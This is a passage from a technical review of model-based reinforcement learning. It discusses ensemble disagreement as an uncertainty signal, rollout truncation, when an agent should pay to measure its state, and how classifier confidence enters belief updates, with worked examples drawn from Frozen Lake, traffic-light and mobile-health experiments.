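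These robots move deterministically, so a large predicted variance can only come from a shortcoming of the model. On slippery ice, the total variance would also penalise actions whose random outcomes the model predicts correctly. The scores may therefore rank differently in random environments.

Lu and colleagues then tested whether the scores could detect the 10% of steps with the largest prediction errors and, separately, the 10% farthest from any recorded state and action. The ensemble standard deviation had an AUROC of 90% for large errors and 79% for distance. The other scores based on variances or means showed a similar gap, while the two log-likelihood and divergence scores were better at detecting distance. For the most extreme 1% of steps, the gap for the standard deviation was smaller, with an AUROC of 93% for large errors and 90% for distance.

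The model's predictions were sometimes accurate far from the data and poor near it. Pseudo-counts are meant to measure familiarity, so an agent that relied on them might reject good predictions and accept bad ones.

The median error rose with the length of the rollout in nearly all the data sets, but within a single rollout the error often spiked and then fell back. This helps training, because a long rollout can contain many accurate transitions after a bad one. It's less helpful to an agent that needs to know where it is. The test restarts the physics simulator from the model's own state at every step, so a low error after a spike means only that the model predicts well from that state, which may still be wrong.

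With suitable penalties, longer rollouts improved performance. Lu and colleagues used the ensemble standard deviation as the penalty and 20-step rollouts on every task. Their average score was 49.0, compared with 34.2 for an earlier method that used at most five steps.

### Stopping where the model is unreliable

Earlier methods often fixed the length of rollouts in advance or increased it on a schedule. Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024), in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, instead end a rollout when it leaves the region where ensemble disagreement is below a threshold. They proved that the true return inside a region of reliable predictions is at least the predicted return minus

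2rΔ × Σ γᵗ(t + 1),

where r is the largest reward, t counts the steps from 0, and Δ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the environment give to the same event. With r = 1, Δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the possible loss is about 1.0 over ten steps, out of a maximum return of 9.6. Over 50 steps it is 18.5 out of 39.5. Even a model that is never wrong by more than one percentage point therefore gives a weak guarantee over long rollouts. An agent can't observe Δ, so the practical algorithm uses disagreement in its place and assumes that members which agree are accurate.

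A threshold on each step can miss small uncertainties that add up. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025), in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore also stop a rollout when its accumulated uncertainty is too high. They treat a simulated state as a noisy message about the real one. If the environment's own noise has variance A and the members' means have variance E, the variance that remains after seeing the simulated state is AE/(A + E). For the sliding cart described earlier, with A = 4 cm², this is 0.36 cm² when the members nearly agree (E = 0.4 cm²) and 3.0 cm² when they don't (E = 12.8 cm²). The method converts each step's remaining variance into an entropy and adds up the entropies along the rollout.

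It also removes the members' disagreement from the simulated states, because switching between members makes rollouts more varied than real trajectories. This makes sense for producing training data, but an agent estimating its own position should keep the disagreement, since it is unknown which member is right.

Stopping rollouts at a stricter disagreement threshold can make the trained policy worse. Ni and colleagues trained ensembles of 100 models, kept one member for each rollout and stopped when disagreement exceeded the highest value in the training data. In most tasks, a quarter of the rollouts reached at least 64 steps, and in some they reached 512. When the researchers lowered the threshold to the 99th percentile of disagreement in the data, the average score on 12 movement tasks fell from 80 to 45. At the 90th percentile it fell to 23. Short rollouts rely heavily on a learned estimate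 of future reward, and without a penalty this estimate became far too high. The result concerns how to train a policy from plausible trajectories and doesn't show that an agent could act for 500 steps without measuring and still know its state.

Disagreement can also control how the dynamics model learns. Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, trained a model of a four-legged robot on its own successive predictions. They stopped each training rollout when five output layers disagreed too much, so rollouts became longer as the model improved.

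| Training rollouts | Error over 32 steps | Error over 160 steps | Simulated steps in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 32 steps | 0.314 | 0.429 | 3,250 |
| 8 steps after a warm-up | 0.274 | 0.458 | 1,090 |
| Adaptive | 0.288 | 0.389 | 924 |

The model trained on eight-step rollouts was the most accurate over 32 steps but the least accurate over 160, so a designer who tests models over only a few steps could choose the wrong one for an agent that rarely measures. Adaptive training gave the lowest error over 160 steps and used 72% less rollout computation than the 32-step version.

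### Why planners find shared mistakes

A planner compares many possible plans and picks the one with the highest predicted reward, which favours plans that the model overrates. Suppose 100 plans are all worth 0, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will average about 2.5, although that plan is also worth 0.

Penalising disagreement removes some of these mistakes, but not those the ensemble members share. In the table below, the penalised value is the predicted value minus twice the disagreement.

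| Plan | True value | Predicted value | Disagreement | Penalised value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Overrated, members disagree | 0 | 9 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Overrated, members agree | 0 | 8 | 0.1 | 7.8 |

Without a penalty, the planner chooses the second plan. With the penalty, it chooses the third, which is just as worthless. Multiplying the disagreement by ten instead of two doesn't help, because the sound plan's score then drops to 0 while the third still scores 7.

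The penalty or cut-off is still worthwhile when most large errors cause disagreement. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a planner for a robot arm that ends a rollout when two ensemble members differ too much. Without this rule, the planner did worse than the policy it was supposed to improve.

Lu and colleagues' exploitation test suggests how much search can weaken the signal. On HalfCheetah, the correlation between the ensemble standard deviation and the true error was 0.82 in the transfer test but 0.61 for policies that had exploited the model. On Hopper it was 0.79 in both. These policies were trained without a penalty on disagreement, so training did not steer them toward places where the members agreed. Training with the penalty would, and the correlation could then fall further.

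Ensemble members are most likely to make the same mistake where their training data lack something important. Zheng, Sukhija and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Soft Robotic Dynamics with Active Exploration*, trained a model of a flexible robot arm in a space without obstacles. When they later placed a solid ball in the arm's path, the model's ten-step forecast showed the arm passing straight through it. Nothing in those data would lead additional members to predict a collision either. A planner searching for the shortest route would choose the path through the ball, and disagreement might give no warning before a measurement showed that the arm had stopped.

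## When is it worth paying to measure the state?

A measurement is worthwhile only if it could change what the agent does next and the change would add more to the agent's return than the measurement costs. An agent can therefore be very unsure of its state and still have no reason to measure it. Suppose its belief is split evenly between two neighbouring squares on the lake, and the best move from both is to the right. The agent will move right whatever a measurement shows, so measuring only lowers its return.

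*Certified Task-Conditioned Active Observability* (2026) makes this part of the problem statement. An observer starts with a finite set of hypotheses, and a fixed map assigns each one a task-relevant label. The observer has to report the label or abstain, so it never needs to tell apart hypotheses with the same label. On the lake, the label could be the best next move.

### The measuring value

Krale and colleagues turned the comparison into a formula, the measuring value. Suppose the agent is about to take action a, and the prediction step gives it the belief b' over its next state. Let Q(s,a') be the return it can expect if it takes action a' in state s and acts well afterwards. Without a measurement, the agent has to choose one next action for the whole belief. The best it can get is

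max over a' of Σ b'(s) Q(s,a').

Call the action that achieves this maximum a*. With a measurement, the agent pays c but can choose the best action for the state it finds, which is worth Σ b'(s) max Q(s,a') on average. Both amounts come one step later, so the discount factor γ applies to them. The difference is

MV(b,a) = −c + γ Σ b'(s) [max Q(s,a') − Q(s,a*)].

The bracket is the loss from taking a* in state s instead of the best action there. It is never negative, and it is zero when a* is the best action. The agent should measure when MV is zero or more.

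In their example, γ is 1 and the agent gives one state a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2. One action earns 1 in the first state and nothing in the second, and another action does the reverse. Without measuring, the agent takes the first action and earns 0.8 on average. If it measures first, it always earns 1 minus the measurement cost c. The measuring value is therefore 0.2 − c, and the measurement is worthwhile for costs up to 0.2.

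The table adds two cases with other beliefs and rewards.

| Belief | Rewards | Average without measuring | Average with a free measurement | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 / 0.50 | Action A earns 1 in both states, B earns 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.80 / 0.20 | A earns 1 only in the first state, B only in the second | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | A earns 1 in the first state and loses 50 in the second, B earns 0 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

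The agent should be willing to pay the most in the last row, where it is most confident. An agent that measured whenever its confidence fell below a threshold would prioritize the three cases in the wrong order. *A Pontryagin Maximum Principle on the Belief Space for Continuous-Time Optimal Control* (2025) likewise found that good policies skip observations when the state is well estimated or the information has little value, and observe more often when a critical decision is near.

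In some problems, though, the agent can decide whether to measure from its uncertainty alone. Suppose it must choose a number u to estimate the unknown state x, with a penalty of (x − u)². Its best choice is the mean of its belief, and the expected penalty is then the variance. A perfect measurement reduces the penalty to zero, so it is worthwhile whenever the variance exceeds the measurement cost, whatever the mean. Knochenhauer, Merkel and Zhang (2024), in *Continuous-Time Dynamic Decision Making with Costly Information*, found such a threshold for a control problem with quadratic costs. Below the threshold the agent should acquire no information, and above it the agent should acquire information continuously, at a rate that rises with the uncertainty. *Optimal Policies for Observing Time Series and Related Restless Bandit Problems* (2017) addresses when threshold policies are optimal in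 a related problem with a one-dimensional state. These results assume linear dynamics with Gaussian noise. They don't carry over to Frozen Lake, where being one square off is fatal next to a hole but harmless in the open.

### Act first, then measure

The exact measuring value is hard to compute, because the value of a measurement now depends on which measurements the agent will buy later. The act-then-measure heuristic of Krale and colleagues simplifies the problem by choosing the action first. The agent picks the action with the highest value of

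Σ b(s) Q_MDP(s,a),

where Q_MDP is the value in the ordinary version of the problem, in which the agent always sees its state. In other words, it chooses as if all doubt about its state will disappear after this step. Only then does it use the measuring value to decide whether to measure. In practice it can use Q_MDP inside the measuring value too, although Krale and colleagues warn that this probably overstates the benefit and leads to unnecessary measurements.

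They proved that, if the agent knows the dynamics, the heuristic loses at most Σ γᵗc, the discounted cost of measuring at every step, compared with the best possible policy. An agent that measures at every step always knows its state, so the ordinary actions are optimal for it, and it falls short of an agent with free measurements only by this cost. The heuristic picks the same kind of actions but skips measurements that aren't worth their cost, so it does at least as well as the agent that always measures. No agent that pays for measurements can do better than one that gets them free, so the heuristic is also within Σ γᵗc of the best possible policy.

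The bound is informative only when each measurement subtracts little from the reward. If each one subtracts 0.05 and γ = 0.95, the bound is 0.40 over ten steps and approaches 1, the entire reward for reaching the goal, over a long episode.

The heuristic does worst when an action creates uncertainty that is expensive to remove. Suppose the agent can take a slippery shortcut or a slightly longer, firm path. It expects to know its position either way, so it takes the shortcut, and then has to measure after every step to avoid getting lost. The firm path would have needed no measurements. Krale and colleagues constructed a problem of this type in which the loss equals the bound. Choosing the action first also makes less sense if the action affects what the agent sees. *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations* (2025) covers such problems, with the pay-to-measure setting as a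 special case.

### Dyna-ATMQ

Krale and colleagues built a learning algorithm, Dyna-ATMQ, on the heuristic. It estimates the transition probabilities from Dirichlet counts and raises a count only when it has measured both ends of a transition. It buys a measurement in two situations:

- **To learn.** The agent is certain of its current state and has measured the chosen action there fewer than 20 times.
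- **To act.** The first condition doesn't hold, but the measuring value, computed from the estimated probabilities, is zero or more.

On the semi-slippery lake, the agent would measure to learn in case B, where it has two tries, and in case C, where it has none. In case A it already has 200 tries, so it would measure only if its next move should depend on whether it landed one square ahead or two. An agent that is unsure where it started doesn't measure to learn, because the result wouldn't raise any count.

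The algorithm also adds a bonus to the value of rarely measured actions, and this bonus shrinks to zero over 20 measured tries. After each real step, the algorithm makes 25 extra updates on simulated experience. A variant called ATMQ leaves out these updates.

Twenty tries give only a rough estimate, and a wrong one can persist. In the 0.8/0.2 example with a cost of 0.1, measuring gains 0.1 on average after subtracting the cost. But about 7% of agents will see the likelier state at least 19 times in 20 tries. They then estimate the benefit of measuring at 0.05 or less and stop measuring, so the count stays at 20 and the estimate is never corrected.

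A poor prior does more damage when observations cost more. *Markov decision processes with observation costs* (2022) simulated an agent that starts with a Beta prior for an unknown probability. With a good prior, raising the cost of an observation from 0.1 to 0.5 barely changed the number of observations (from 22.5 to 21.2), and at 0.75 it fell to 17.6. With a poor prior and a cost of 0.75, the agent ended with a negative return and a 95% interval that was still 0.5 wide.

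Krale and colleagues first tested their algorithm on a tiny problem with the same odds. One action leads from the start to a good state with probability 0.8 and to a bad one otherwise. The agent can then claim a reward, which is 1 in the good state and 0 in the bad one, or go back and try again. If it never measures, it earns 0.8 on average. If it always measures, at a cost of c each time, and retries after a bad result, it needs 1/0.8 = 1.25 measurements on average and earns 1 − 1.25c. Measuring is therefore worthwhile only up to a cost of 0.16, instead of 0.2, because the agent has to measure again after each bad result.

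They compared the two variants with AMRL-Q and observe-then-plan, a method by Nam, Fleming and Brunskill that measures at every step during an initial phase and then gives the learned model to a general-purpose planner. The table shows the average return after training.

| Measurement cost | Best possible | ATMQ | Dyna-ATMQ | AMRL-Q | Observe-then-plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
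| 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

Each figure is an average over the last 50 episodes of five runs, so differences of 0.02 could be due to chance. Measuring was still worthwhile at a measurement cost of 0.10. Dyna-ATMQ still measured about once per episode at that cost, but observe-then-plan had stopped measuring.

The next test used the 4 × 4 Frozen Lake with a measurement cost of 0.05. On the slippery version, the agent moves in its chosen direction or in one of the two perpendicular directions, each with probability 1/3.

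| | Deterministic, return | Semi-slippery, return | Semi-slippery, measurements | Slippery, return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATMQ | 1.00 | 0.75 | 2.65 | 0.02 |
| Dyna-ATMQ | 1.00 | 0.65 | 2.95 | 0.03 |
| AMRL-Q | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Observe-then-plan | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.04 |

With measurement costs added back to the returns, ATMQ succeeded about 88% of the time on the semi-slippery ice and Dyna-ATMQ about 80%, twice the rates of the two agents that didn't measure. With five runs, the gap between the two variants may be due to chance. Krale and colleagues had to modify the code for observe-then-plan, so its score may understate how well the method works. The returns of ATMQ and Dyna-ATMQ fell quickly as the lake grew, but they stayed above zero on much larger lakes than AMRL-Q's did.

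These returns exclude the penalties for measuring during training. The standard 4 × 4 lake has 11 squares from which the agent can move, with four actions each, so a threshold of 20 requires up to 880 measurements. At 0.05 each, the penalties could total 44, equal to the reward from 44 successful episodes. A fixed threshold also requires as many measurements for an action the agent will never need again as for one it uses in every episode.

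### Why AMRL-Q stops measuring

AMRL-Q never measures after training because its calculations assume that the guessed state is correct. They therefore include the penalty for measuring but not the reward lost when a guess is wrong.

Krale and colleagues traced this to the update rule. In their account, each step updates both the "measure" and the "estimate" entry for the chosen action, using the same reward and the same next state. The only difference is the cost. If D is the "measure" entry minus the "estimate" entry, each update gives

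D ← (1 − α)D − αc,

so D tends to −c whatever the rewards are. With a head start of 0.1, α = 0.1 and a cost of 0.05, D turns negative after 11 tries. From then on the agent measures only when it picks an action at random to explore.

Bellinger and colleagues reported that AMRL-Q saves measurements without harming the learned policy, which agrees with its perfect score on the deterministic lake. On the semi-slippery lake, however, the harm is large. The problem gets worse as the number of possible next states grows, because the algorithm ignores all but the most likely one, whose probability may be only just above 1/N when there are N possible states.

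### When the model itself is uncertain

Dyna-ATMQ computes the measuring value from its best estimate of the transition probabilities. A cautious designer might instead give the agent a range for each probability and have it plan for the worst case. Krale, Simão and colleagues (2023) showed in *Robust Active Measuring under Model Uncertainty* that such an agent may measure less when it is less certain of the probabilities.

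In one of their examples, the agent's first move takes it to a lucky or an unlucky state. A risky action then earns 1 in the lucky state and loses 1 in the unlucky one, while a safe action earns 0 in both. A measurement costs 0.2. The agent has only an upper bound, p, on the probability of the unlucky state, and it plans as if the probability were exactly p. Measuring lets it take the risky action only in the lucky state, so it calculates an expected reward of 1 − p − 0.2. If p is 0.5, this is 0.3, and the agent measures. If p is 0.9, it is −0.1, so the agent takes the safe action and earns 0. The true probability could be 0.5 in both cases, and the second agent would then miss out on an average gain of 0.3. An agent with no data, as in case C, would plan as if the unlucky state were certain, so it would see no value in measuring.

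The worst case can also depend on whether the agent measures. Suppose the right action earns 0.8 in one state and 1 in the other, the wrong action earns nothing, and the two states can have any probabilities. If the agent measures, the worst case is that it is certain to be in the poorer state, where it earns 0.8. If it doesn't measure, the worst case is a probability of 5/9 for the poorer state and 4/9 for the other, which makes both actions equally good and gives an expected reward of about 0.44. Not knowing the state therefore lowers the reward more than being in the poorer state does. Measuring raises the worst-case reward by about 0.36, which is the most reward worth giving up to measure.

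The proposed remedy is measurement leniency. The agent still chooses actions cautiously, but it also measures whenever that looks worthwhile under a less pessimistic model, such as one that uses the middle of each range. The extra measurements can lose it at most c per step, so the worst-case loss has the same form as the bound for the act-then-measure heuristic. In a maze, two lenient versions collected more reward than the purely cautious agents when the uncertainty was smaller than planned, and slightly less when it was as large as planned or larger. In a drone simulation with 39,204 states, leniency made no significant difference.

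### Measurements that do harm later

The measuring value also rests on the assumption that a measurement has no effect on the environment and only incurs a fixed penalty. But a survey on a health app may annoy the user and make later advice less effective. For such cases, Gao and colleagues split the advantage of measuring into an immediate effect and a delayed effect. The immediate effect is the gain from knowing the state when choosing the next action. It is never negative, because an informed agent can always do what it would have done without the information. The delayed effect is the change in later rewards caused by the measurement itself, and it can outweigh the gain. For example, a survey that raises today's expected reward by 0.2 but lowers the expected reward on each of the next ten days by 0.03 isn't worth sending, even if there is no penalty for sending it.

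They simulated 42 users of HeartSteps, an app that encourages physical activity, based on data from real participants. The hidden state was the user's commitment to being active. When surveys did no harm, an agent that always sent them did best, and one that learned when to send them did nearly as well. When surveys did harm, either the learning agent or an agent that never sent surveys did best, depending on how much the hidden state mattered for the choice of action. Never sending surveys became a much worse option when the data the app collected without them, such as bouts of unprompted exercise, no longer carried information about commitment. Dyna-ATMQ generally got less reward than the other methods, because it had to divide continuous quantities into a few discrete states and couldn't detect small changes in reward.

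### A Bayesian variant

Rawashdeh (2025), in *Optimizing Algorithms for Mobile Health Interventions with Active Querying Optimization*, changed how the act-then-measure agent learns its values. The Bayesian version stores a mean and a variance σ² for each Q. Each update moves the mean towards the new result by the fraction

K = σ² / (σ² + τ²),

where τ² is the assumed noise, and then multiplies σ² by 1 − K. Early results therefore have a large influence and later ones a small influence.

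On the 4 × 4 semi-slippery lake, the Bayesian agent settled within about 100 episodes and earned 0.64, against 0.53 for the ordinary agent, with 6.4 measurements per episode instead of 5.7. On the slippery lake, it made 84 measurements per episode and its return was −3.64, compared with 4 measurements and −0.17 for the ordinary agent. Adding back the measurement costs shows that the Bayesian agent reached the goal in about 55% of episodes and the ordinary one in about 4%. The measurements helped it reach the goal, but they cost about 4.2 per episode, more than the average reward of 0.55.

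In a mobile-health simulator with 500 decision days, the Bayesian agent sent surveys more than 80% of the time throughout, while the ordinary agent settled at just under 40%. Both earned slightly positive rewards, with no lasting upward trend. The simulator breaks several of the method's assumptions, since its surveys reduce engagement and its continuous quantities have to fit into 64 states.

Rawashdeh attributes the excess measuring to variances that stay high, but the update equations make this doubtful. Each update raises 1/σ² by exactly 1/τ², whatever the result, so the variance falls for any action the agent keeps updating. The measuring value also uses only the means.

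Errors in the means could produce the same behaviour. The measuring value compares a separate maximum for each state with a single maximum for the whole belief, and random errors inflate the separate maxima more. Suppose two states are equally likely and two actions are equally good in both, so a measurement is worthless. If the four estimated values have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.3, a measurement will appear to be worth 0.05 on average, which equals the cost of measuring on the lake. Gao and colleagues warn of this bias and reduce it with double Q-learning, which uses one set of estimates to pick the best action and another to estimate its value.

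### Learning how long to go without measuring

An agent can also decide when to measure without a state estimator or confidence signal. After each measurement, it chooses how long to act before the next one, and learns from the rewards which intervals work. *Continuous-Time Markov Decision Processes with Controlled Observations* (2019) computes the best action and waiting time together when the dynamics are known. In 2023, Bellinger and colleagues developed DMSOA, a deep learning version.

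DMSOA has two neural networks. The first picks an action from the last measured state, and the second uses that state and action to pick a number k. The agent repeats the action k times and measures the state after the last repetition. It receives the task's reward only for that last step, on the grounds that an agent can't observe its reward without measuring. For each unmeasured step it gets a fixed bonus, usually set slightly above the ordinary reward. In Cartpole, a measured step earns 1 and an unmeasured step earns 1.1.

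The researchers compared DMSOA with their earlier agent, which acts on the last measured state and a flag marking it as stale. They trained each agent from 20 random starting points. The table shows the share of steps on which each agent took a measurement.

| | DMSOA | Earlier agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 44% | 73% |
| Acrobot | 69% | 49% |
| Lunar Lander | 39% | 75% |

DMSOA kept the pole up for longer than the earlier agent, swung the two-part arm of Acrobot over its target sooner, landed the spacecraft in Lunar Lander more often and won more points in the video game Pong. However, it measured more often on Acrobot, and its total reward on Lunar Lander was slightly lower because the earlier agent took longer to land and collected more bonuses on the way.

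The measurement intervals DMSOA learned are consistent with a good confidence signal. On Cartpole, where the motion is regular, the best policy repeated each action three times before measuring. In Pong, DMSOA measured less while the ball was moving away from its paddle. The earlier agent often stopped measuring once it predicted a win, and when that prediction was wrong it generally lost the point.

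Later work supports the general idea. *When to Sense and Control?* (Treven et al., 2024) reports that standard algorithms interacted far less often with a continuous-time system when they could choose the timing, and performed as well or better.

None of this shows that confidence signals are unnecessary. The 2023 experiments didn't include an agent that uses one, such as Dyna-ATMQ. DMSOA can only repeat a single action between measurements, which helps little on a lake where the route has to turn. In an unfamiliar state, its neural network extrapolates to choose k, and nothing warns the agent that it has no experience there. If the measurement cost changes, DMSOA has to learn new intervals, whereas an agent with a state estimator can put the new cost into the formula.

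### Where disagreement and class probabilities would enter

Two experiments come close to using these signals to decide when to observe. In one, *Active Observing in Continuous-time Control*, Holt, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2023) simulate many possible futures with a learned dynamics model and schedule an observation for when the variance of the predicted reward passes a threshold. They prove that observing at regular intervals is not always optimal, and their irregular schedule did better in a cancer simulation. Reward variance excludes uncertainty that doesn't affect the reward, but it still doesn't measure the value of an observation. For example, if an agent is equally likely to be in either of two squares, and moving right is the best action from both but earns 1 from one and 0 from the other, the variance is 0.25 but a measurement has no value because it wouldn't change the action.

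*Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance through Uncertainty-Based Adaptive Planning with Diffusion* (2024) averages the class probabilities of an ensemble and replans from the latest observations when the entropy of the average exceeds a threshold. The classes are actions, not states, and high entropy triggers replanning rather than an extra measurement.

No published experiment appears to use ensemble disagreement or a classifier's probabilities to compute the measuring value, so the following analysis is untested.

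Class probabilities would supply the belief b'. The formula uses their actual values, so a good ranking isn't enough. Take the 0.8/0.2 example with a measurement cost of 0.1, and suppose an overconfident classifier outputs 0.95 and 0.05. The agent calculates a benefit of 0.05 and doesn't measure. The true benefit is 0.2, so it loses an average of 0.1 each time. Temperature scaling on measured transitions would reduce this loss.

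A calibrated probability can also save the agent some computation by ruling out some measurements. Let q be the highest probability in the belief and L the most return that a wrong action can lose. An agent that acts on the likeliest state chooses a wrong action with probability at most 1 − q, so a measurement can gain at most γ(1 − q)L. With q = 0.97 and L = 1, the gain is at most 0.03, so the agent can rule out a measurement that costs 0.05. However, a low q doesn't prove that a measurement is worthwhile.

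Ensemble disagreement could replace the threshold of 20 visits in the other half of Dyna-ATMQ's rule for problems whose states rarely repeat. The split ensemble described earlier, whose members predict 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, has the same average belief as five members that all predict 0.5, and so the same measuring value. But only the split ensemble's disagreement suggests that a measurement would also improve the model. The value of that improvement depends on how often the agent will use it. If it raises the return by 0.01 per episode, the agent recovers a measurement cost of 0.05 after five episodes. Treven et al. (2023), in *Efficient Exploration in Continuous-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that choosing measurement times from the data can reduce the number of samples needed for learning, though they used Gaussian processes instead of ensembles.

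With an ensemble, it matters whether you average the members' beliefs before calculating the value of measuring or average the values calculated for each member. Suppose half the members are certain of one state and half are certain of another. Each state requires a different action, the right action is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and measuring costs c. Measuring can't improve the choice of action if a member's belief is certain, so each member's value is −c, and so is the average. Averaging the beliefs first gives even odds and a value of 0.5 − c, which is correct for an agent that doesn't know which members to believe.

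Using disagreement in the rule would also introduce its known weaknesses. A bootstrapped ensemble of count tables shows no disagreement after two tries with the same outcome, so in case B the agent would stop measuring 18 tries before Dyna-ATMQ does. Khan and Šiljak found that disagreement becomes less reliable over longer predictions, which is when an agent that skips measurements needs it most. Before relying on it, they suggest an easy check of whether the model's inputs contain enough information to identify the quantity being estimated. If the inputs don't, as with the slippery floor in their robot experiment, the ensemble members can agree on a wrong state, and the agent will then skip the measurement that would correct it.

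## How should a perception model's confidence enter the belief?

The agents in the previous section mostly chose between a perfect measurement and no information. Many agents also have a camera, which gives them information of uncertain quality at every step. The perception model's confidence determines how much weight each image gets in the belief update. If that confidence is too high, one bad image can replace a sound belief with a wrong one.

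### A belief update without an observation model

The textbook update needs an observation model O(z|s), the probability of receiving observation z in state s. If p(s') is the probability that the prediction step gives to state s', the new belief is

b'(s') = O(z|s') p(s') / Σ O(z|s) p(s), with the sum running over all states s.

When z is an image, nobody can write down O, because it would need a probability for every possible picture of a red light. A classifier provides the reverse, a probability for each state given the image. Schäfers and colleagues connect the two with Bayes' rule:

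O(z|s) = Pr(s|z) Pr(z) / Pr(s).

The term Pr(z) is the same for every state, so it cancels in the update. Putting the classifier's output f(s|z) in place of Pr(s|z) leaves

b'(s') ∝ f(s'|z) p(s') / Pr(s').

The update therefore divides the classifier's output by the class prior Pr(s'), the probability of each state before anyone has seen the image. Schäfers and colleagues assume that this prior is uniform, so it cancels too. The new belief is the classifier's output times the predicted belief, rescaled to sum to one. They prove that this matches the textbook update if the classifier's probabilities are exactly right.

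The uniform prior is safe only if the training images contain each state about equally often, because a classifier also learns how common each class was in training. Suppose 80% of the training images showed a red light and 20% a green one. A completely dark image contains no information about the colour, so a well-calibrated classifier outputs 0.8 for red. If the estimator multiplies its belief by the classifier's outputs directly, one dark image raises the belief in red from 0.5 to 0.80, a second raises it to 0.94 and a third to 0.98. Dividing the outputs by the training frequencies, 0.8 and 0.2, gives both colours the same weight, so the belief stays at 0.5.

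Other sensors add further factors to the product. In the junction example, the car also uses sound to detect an ambulance, and the update multiplies in the probability of the sound observation. The classifier then has to recognise only three colours, not all 42 combinations of colour, position and siren.

### One overconfident image

Suppose a light is either red or green, and the prediction step gives red a probability of 0.95. The light is red, but the next image is blurred and the classifier gives green the higher probability.

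| Classifier's probability of green | Factor applied to the odds of green | New belief in red |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2.3 | 0.89 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0.68 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.16 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 0.02 |

If 70% of images like this one show a green light, the correct output is 0.70 and the agent should still be fairly sure of red. If the classifier outputs 0.99 instead, the agent becomes 84% sure of green. Expected calibration error is almost the same for outputs of 0.99 and 0.999, but the belief update gives 0.999 ten times the weight. A classifier with a low average error can therefore make the belief badly wrong through a few extreme outputs.

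The update also treats the errors in successive images as independent. If the model gives green a probability of 0.70 in each of ten images, the belief in green rises from 0.50 to 0.9998. That is correct if the errors are independent, but not if the same fog is in all ten images.

An output of exactly zero is worse, because it rules a state out. If every state gets a zero from either the classifier or the prediction step, their product is zero everywhere, and Schäfers and colleagues restart from a uniform belief.

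### Thresholding and blending

Schäfers and colleagues tested two safeguards. Both use an uncertainty score u between 0 and 1 for each image.

Thresholding keeps the classifier's output when u is at most a limit ε and replaces that output with a uniform distribution otherwise. A uniform distribution cancels in the update, so the agent ignores the image and keeps its predicted belief.

Blending mixes the two. With K classes and u below 0.5, the update uses

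u × (1/K) + (1 − u) × f(s|z),

and for higher values of u it ignores the image. In the example with an output of 0.99 for green, a score of u = 0.4 reduces the output to 0.79. The belief in red is then 0.83 instead of 0.16.

Thresholding and blending don't help if the uncertainty score comes from the same overconfident probability. One of the scores tested is 1 minus the highest probability, which gives 0.01 here. A threshold of 0.1 therefore accepts the image unchanged. Blending lowers the output only to 0.985, and the belief in red is still just 0.22.

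### Results with clean images

The experiments used three environments with known dynamics. In Intersection, the car sees real photographs of traffic lights. Its reward falls by 1 for each step it waits, by 100 if it crosses on red, and by a further 200 if it crosses in front of an ambulance. In FlowerGrid, each square of a 5 × 5 grid has its own species of flower, and the agent sees a photograph of that species. It must pick one particular flower, avoid poisonous ones and then reach the goal for a reward of 100. In this version of Frozen Lake, the agent sees a picture showing its position, and the ice switches at random between firm and slippery.

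The classifiers were right on more than 80% of test images. The table shows average discounted returns over 1,000 episodes. The safeguards used Monte Carlo dropout as the uncertainty score, with a threshold of 0.1.

| Method | Intersection | FlowerGrid | Frozen Lake, 4 × 4 | Frozen Lake, 8 × 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect recognition | −3.32 | 57.8 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Belief update, no safeguard | −3.57 | 56.6 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
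| Belief update, thresholding | −4.47 | 52.3 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Belief update, blending | −4.11 | 56.5 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Latest classifier output as the belief | −3.41 | 45.1 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Deep reinforcement learning from images | −6.35 | 34.5 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| Images ignored | −15.4 | 24.3 | 0.45 | 0.23 |

The plain belief update came close to perfect recognition in every environment. It did much better than using only the latest classifier output in FlowerGrid, where the classifier was least accurate and the agent could use its previous belief to correct mistakes. In the other environments, remembering earlier images made little or no difference. With clean images, thresholding lowered the return in two environments because it also discards good predictions.

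### Results with corrupted images

Schäfers and colleagues then corrupted a growing share of the images with black and white pixels. In one test the noise reduced the classifier's accuracy to about 40%, and in another it replaced the whole image. In FlowerGrid and Frozen Lake, all three versions of the belief update kept performing well. Until almost every image was corrupted, they beat an agent that ignored its images. Deep reinforcement learning sometimes did worse than that agent.

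The exception was Intersection, where returns fell further because the classifier was often confident and wrong about noisy traffic lights. Schäfers and colleagues conclude that uncertainty scores can't detect such predictions. Temperature scaling didn't help either. The fitted temperature was 0.961, which made the classifier slightly more confident.

The best threshold also depended on the environment. Stricter thresholds improved returns in Intersection when many images were noisy, but lowered them in FlowerGrid, where using no safeguard worked best. Schäfers and colleagues suggest that the flower classifier usually spread its probability over only a few of the 25 species, so its output was still better than a uniform distribution. For example, both safeguards would discard an output of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for three species if they used the highest probability as the confidence score. But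 that output rules out 22 squares, which may be enough to locate the agent once it has combined the image with its prediction.

The noise level supports this explanation. An accuracy of 40% is ten times better than guessing among 25 species but hardly better than guessing among three colours, so the noisy flower photographs still contained a lot of information and the noisy traffic lights very little.

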